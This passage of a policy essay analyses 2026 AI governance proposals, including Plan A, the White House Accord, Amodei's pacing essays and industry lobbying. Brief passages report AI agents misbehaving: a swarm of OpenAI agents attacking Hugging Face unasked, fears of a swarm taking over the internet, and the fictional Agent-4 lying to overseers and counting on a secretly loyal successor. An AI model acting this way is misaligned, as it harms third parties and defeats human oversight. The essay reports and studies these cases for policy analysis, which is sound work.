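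Each country would regulate its own companies. Verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Even if the four big technology companies spent all of their planned $725 billion of investment in 2026 on data centres, verification would add at most about $7 billion. Companies would probably accept this cost. They would object much more to the capability ceiling, because it would stop the leader from pulling ahead.

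Alexander tells such opponents that a safe transition would make everyone richer. He promises Andreessen a cure for cancer by 2035 and the economist Tyler Cowen triple-digit economic growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors could all keep selling AI. This is a better offer to industry than anything in the three earlier proposals for restraint, and it might win over investors who own shares in many companies.

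But an investor would have to believe the group's forecasts to find the offer attractive, and the leading laboratory might still prefer a chance at the whole market. The companies would probably also have to give up much of the new wealth, because the plan includes a yearly payment to every citizen, starting at $25,000 in 2033. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $8.5 trillion a year, nearly 12 times the four companies' planned investment in 2026. Alexander says extreme growth would make this easy to afford, but the government would still have to collect the money, presumably much of it from the AI industry.

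He says little about how the president would defeat companies that refused the offer. In his account, the two governments "simply tell" chip makers to sell only to licensed customers. He also says that the United States is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave realistically and try to cheat when it benefits them. This is a reasonable way to test whether a treaty would survive Chinese cheating, but a poor way to test whether it would survive American lobbying, because it assumes that the US government resists the lobbyists.

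### Recommending a plan that few may follow

Kokotajlo and his colleagues give their Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopted it, the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent. He recommends it anyway because he considers every alternative worse.

Another of Kokotajlo's reasons, according to Alexander, is that the plan is supposed to set a minimum standard for other policies. If a politician wants to ban data centres or gut safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result is at least as good as Plan A. Alexander adds Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

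According to Semafor, accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject the plan's premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement was confused about the plan's audience and asked whether it was meant for people who would then persuade politicians. Another reader, Toby Tremlett, guessed that politicians' staff would read it and that it would improve its authors' chances of being hired as advisers.

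Kokotajlo's defence is sound but incomplete. People should be able to say what a good policy would be even if nobody in power wants it, and a 5 to 20 percent chance justifies a lot of effort if the alternative may be extinction. But the plan's readers also need to know what would raise that chance. A senator's aide who finds Plan A convincing will need an answer to the industry's lobbyists, as will the legislators ControlAI briefs.

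### If the company controls what officials know

Plan A would give officials much more information than the government has in *AI 2027*. Chinese auditors would watch American data centres, much as they would under MIRI's treaty, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor each model's actions. OpenBrain could not easily hide a large training run from all of them, and Agent-4 could not rely on its successor being secretly loyal to it.

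A government can know what a data centre is doing without knowing whether a model is safe. In *AI 2027*, the government knows where OpenBrain's computers are and even has staff inside the company, but it cannot tell whether Agent-4 is lying. Plan A could have the same problem if only the developer understood a model well enough to interpret the warning signs. Open safety research would help more than an inventory of chips, because it would let outside experts check the developer's conclusions.

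As with MIRI's treaty, the information problem would begin before anyone signed a deal. If the companies hid alarming test results or explained them away, the president might never call Beijing. The group hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters will later help voters and politicians make better decisions. Those forecasters would probably run on the same companies' models, so officials would need a way to check their advice, such as comparing forecasts from rival developers.

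A government could reduce its dependence much earlier and without China's agreement. In the story, the Defense Department already has a contract with OpenBrain by the end of 2026, and OpenBrain accepts new security conditions to stay on good terms with the White House. Officials could have used that contract to demand direct access to the models for their own testers and to protect employees who reported safety problems.

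## When firms ask for limits and the government declines

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's executives never ask the President for a law to slow the company down. During 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that AI development needed limits, and the US government declined to impose them by law. Miotti, Aguirre and MIRI's researchers mostly plan instead for a government that is willing to impose limits and an industry that resists or complies.

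### From an open letter to a voluntary accord

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names.

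The request was modest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it as asking for mechanisms to use later. The signers did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A government could have agreed by funding verification research, without delaying any models. Altman went a little further the next day and said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

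OpenAI had already published a blueprint for national rules on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The blueprint would not let an evaluator block a release.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

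He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with roughly the same access as an employee, and immediately committed Anthropic to this. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Some agreements between laboratories would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

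President Trump disagreed. He has argued that China could close the gap and that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company under the Accord monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses both, and a board committee oversees everything. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a significant positive step".

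Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal duties and that Trump said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet to write the standards. On December 3 they agreed with officials to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A deadline makes it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but a company that fails its audit can keep training its models.

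Aguirre had made this objection in June, when Trump signed an earlier executive order on AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he called the order an important step but said "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

### The November proposals

Amodei then asked for a law and set out five principles in his November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them in full. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks before they trained it or used it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this period. Authorities could also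 block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. The company called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI did not propose a law or name anyone to enforce the limits.

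It did suggest a measure, called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

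A threshold based on perplexity would adjust to better algorithms, which a compute cap cannot do. But a model's perplexity depends on which text it reads and how the software divides that text into pieces, so a regulator would have to specify both. Developers also make models more capable by having them practise tasks, which need not improve their prediction of ordinary text, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations too and concedes that interpreting the standards will take judgment, a weakness that ControlAI's vaguer prohibitions share.

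Neither Amodei nor OpenAI proposes a compute cap, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's limit on superintelligence is the closest to what the plans propose, since ControlAI would also prohibit systems that surpass people. But ControlAI would keep its prohibition for 20 years, whereas OpenAI expects to change its limit.

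The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays from the group's model:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, as Anthropic is now testing | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

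The waiting period gains so little time because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new model's advantage over it. The estimates are very uncertain, and the first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, five months is one forty-eighth of the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for. Lifland thinks the waiting period is promising but would make it longer. He prefers caps on the computation that companies use for AI research, and wants the United States to pause that research as soon as possible while it negotiates with China.

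### How the industry divides

| Group | Position on limits in 2026 | Bills and money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, a waiting period and power to block models | Supports three chip export bills; gave $40 million to a group that wants stricter rules |
| OpenAI | Rising limits on superintelligence | Proposed a federal framework; its president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future |
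| Google and Meta | Voluntary controls under the Accord | Meta put $65 million into its own super PACs |
| Nvidia | Voluntary controls under the Accord | Lobbied against limits on chip exports |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposition to state AI laws | Its founders gave $25 million to Leading the Future |
| Laboratory employees | Tools for slowing development | OpenAI staff objected to their president's donation |

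OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with its statements. Greg Brockman, its president, signed the November statement with Altman after helping to pay for the campaign against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He may have changed his mind, or he may want national limits but dislike state ones. His donation was also personal, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI than a company payment would be.

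In California, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan to let the attorney general approve private bodies that would certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, which would have been worth money to the companies. AB 1405 began as a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill, in its original form, would have limited training, so support for them is weak evidence about whether a laboratory would accept a cap.

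Anthropic's interests conflict most openly with Nvidia's. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres in other countries. He argues that a larger American lead would give companies room to be careful. Nvidia's Jensen Huang personally persuaded Trump in 2025 to lift a ban on H20 chip sales to China, according to Phenomenal World (2025). If Amodei got both his waiting period and his export controls, Nvidia would lose Chinese sales at once and might later lose some American sales if laboratories expanded more slowly.

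Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could survive a slowdown more easily than a company that sells little besides AI. But they also have reason to use a rival's pause to catch up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was delaying its next training run.

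Start-ups and their investors also worry about who will write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Amodei's readers that it would be established laboratories with large legal teams. He also complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam has a commercial reason to dislike regulation, but his second complaint is fair and applies equally to ControlAI's brief for Britain.

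### Why would a company ask for limits?

The most charitable explanation is the collective action problem that Scher and colleagues describe, in which the laboratories are worried but competition keeps them from acting. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

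Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

How much the delay mattered is less clear. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus on October 26, and it released new models on November 9. *Same Song, New Ticker* still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Using his model, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since smaller research projects continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

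The economist Bruce Yandle offered a less flattering explanation of such requests in 1983. Some American towns and states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers liked the bans because they profited when the legal shops closed for the day. On this account, safety campaigners are the Baptists of AI policy and the leading laboratories are the bootleggers, although one company may well employ people with both kinds of motive.

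*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration agreed the federal review framework of August 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading firms, that it kept the text private, and that smaller laboratories objected. A small developer cannot easily comply with rules that only its larger competitors have read. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A crackdown would help to protect both the United States' lead and Anthropic's sales.

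But Amodei's waiting period is a strange rule for a bootlegger to want, because it applies only when a model is significantly more capable and so falls mainly on whichever company is ahead. A competitor well behind could keep using everything it has. His principles also exempt companies far from the frontier, although the security standards could become a serious barrier for a company about to reach it.

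A company might also ask for a mild law to avoid a severe one. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Sanders and Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence. An industry that expects some law has a strong reason to help write it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, wants one harmonised national approach, though he says preemption is not a goal in itself. The FRONTIER Act's three-year block on state rules would achieve much of that.

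This explanation fits OpenAI's June blueprint better than it fits Amodei's essay. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal one. In November, Amodei went further, writing that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that mainly wanted to avoid stricter rules would not give up protection from both stricter state laws and lawsuits. The letter from employees also came more than three months before the election.

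Statements alone cannot show which of the three kinds a company is, because all three would say they want sensible national rules. Their reactions should differ when someone amends the bill.

| Change to a federal bill | Worried company held back by competition | Company that wants protection from rivals | Company that wants to avoid stricter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government pays small developers' compliance costs | Supports it | Opposes it | Cares little |
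| States may pass stricter laws | Supports it | Probably supports it | Opposes it |
| Every developer, including China's, gets the same strict training limit | Supports it | Opposes it | Opposes it |

Congress has not yet voted on any of these choices. The second choice will probably come up before the others, because Trahan has proposed letting more protective state laws survive. If OpenAI still backs the bill with that change, it would be good evidence that the company's goal was not preemption. Lobbying records would be better evidence than press releases, since a company can praise a bill in public while its lobbyists ask for a higher threshold.

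The last row is less conclusive than it looks. Amodei opposes a halt, but he also believes that people can build AI safely and that a halt would help authoritarian states. Someone with those beliefs would oppose MIRI's treaty even if they had no money at stake.

For now, genuine worry seems the best explanation of Anthropic's position, though some of the details also give the company a commercial advantage. There is too little evidence to say the same of OpenAI, whose limits nobody enforces yet. Sincerity would not guarantee a good law in either case, because even a worried chief executive will choose limits that his own company can accept.

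### A government with its own reasons

In 2026 the government did not act even after the leading firms stopped opposing limits. The record of state bills suggests that industry opposition weakens laws, but a government's independence from industry is no use if the government itself does not want the measure.

Part of the industry may still have influenced the refusal. Trump turned down what Anthropic wanted, but his decision suited Andreessen Horowitz. Companies have also told officials for years that regulation would make the US lose the race with China. Ending all lobbying now would not change that belief, and a president can worry about China, growth and military power without being lobbied.

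His administration can also restrain AI companies when it sees a security reason. Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These decisions cost two leading companies sales and required no new act of Congress. But they limited who could use finished models and didn't make either company stop training its next one, as one would expect from a government that wants the technology for its own side.

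Better evidence about China might do more to change such a government's mind than a ban on lobbying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely by learning from their models, techniques and published ideas. If American laboratories held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would get to learn from them about six months later, so the real gap might hardly shrink. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and theft of American secrets could make them wrong, but they weaken the claim that any American limit would let China win the race.

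The plans therefore face two obstacles, and most of them account for only one or none. Even if ControlAI's briefings persuaded a majority in Congress and several laboratories endorsed the bill, the president could still veto it because he thinks it helps Beijing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto as a chance to get a light-touch law.

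Under that threat, a bill's sponsors would value industry support even more, because a president who fears slowing American companies might listen if those companies asked for the law. The sponsors would presumably have to limit the bill to what the companies accept, which could include outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of two or three months. These would all be real progress on the Accord. Adding MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would lose the bill both Amodei's support and the president's.
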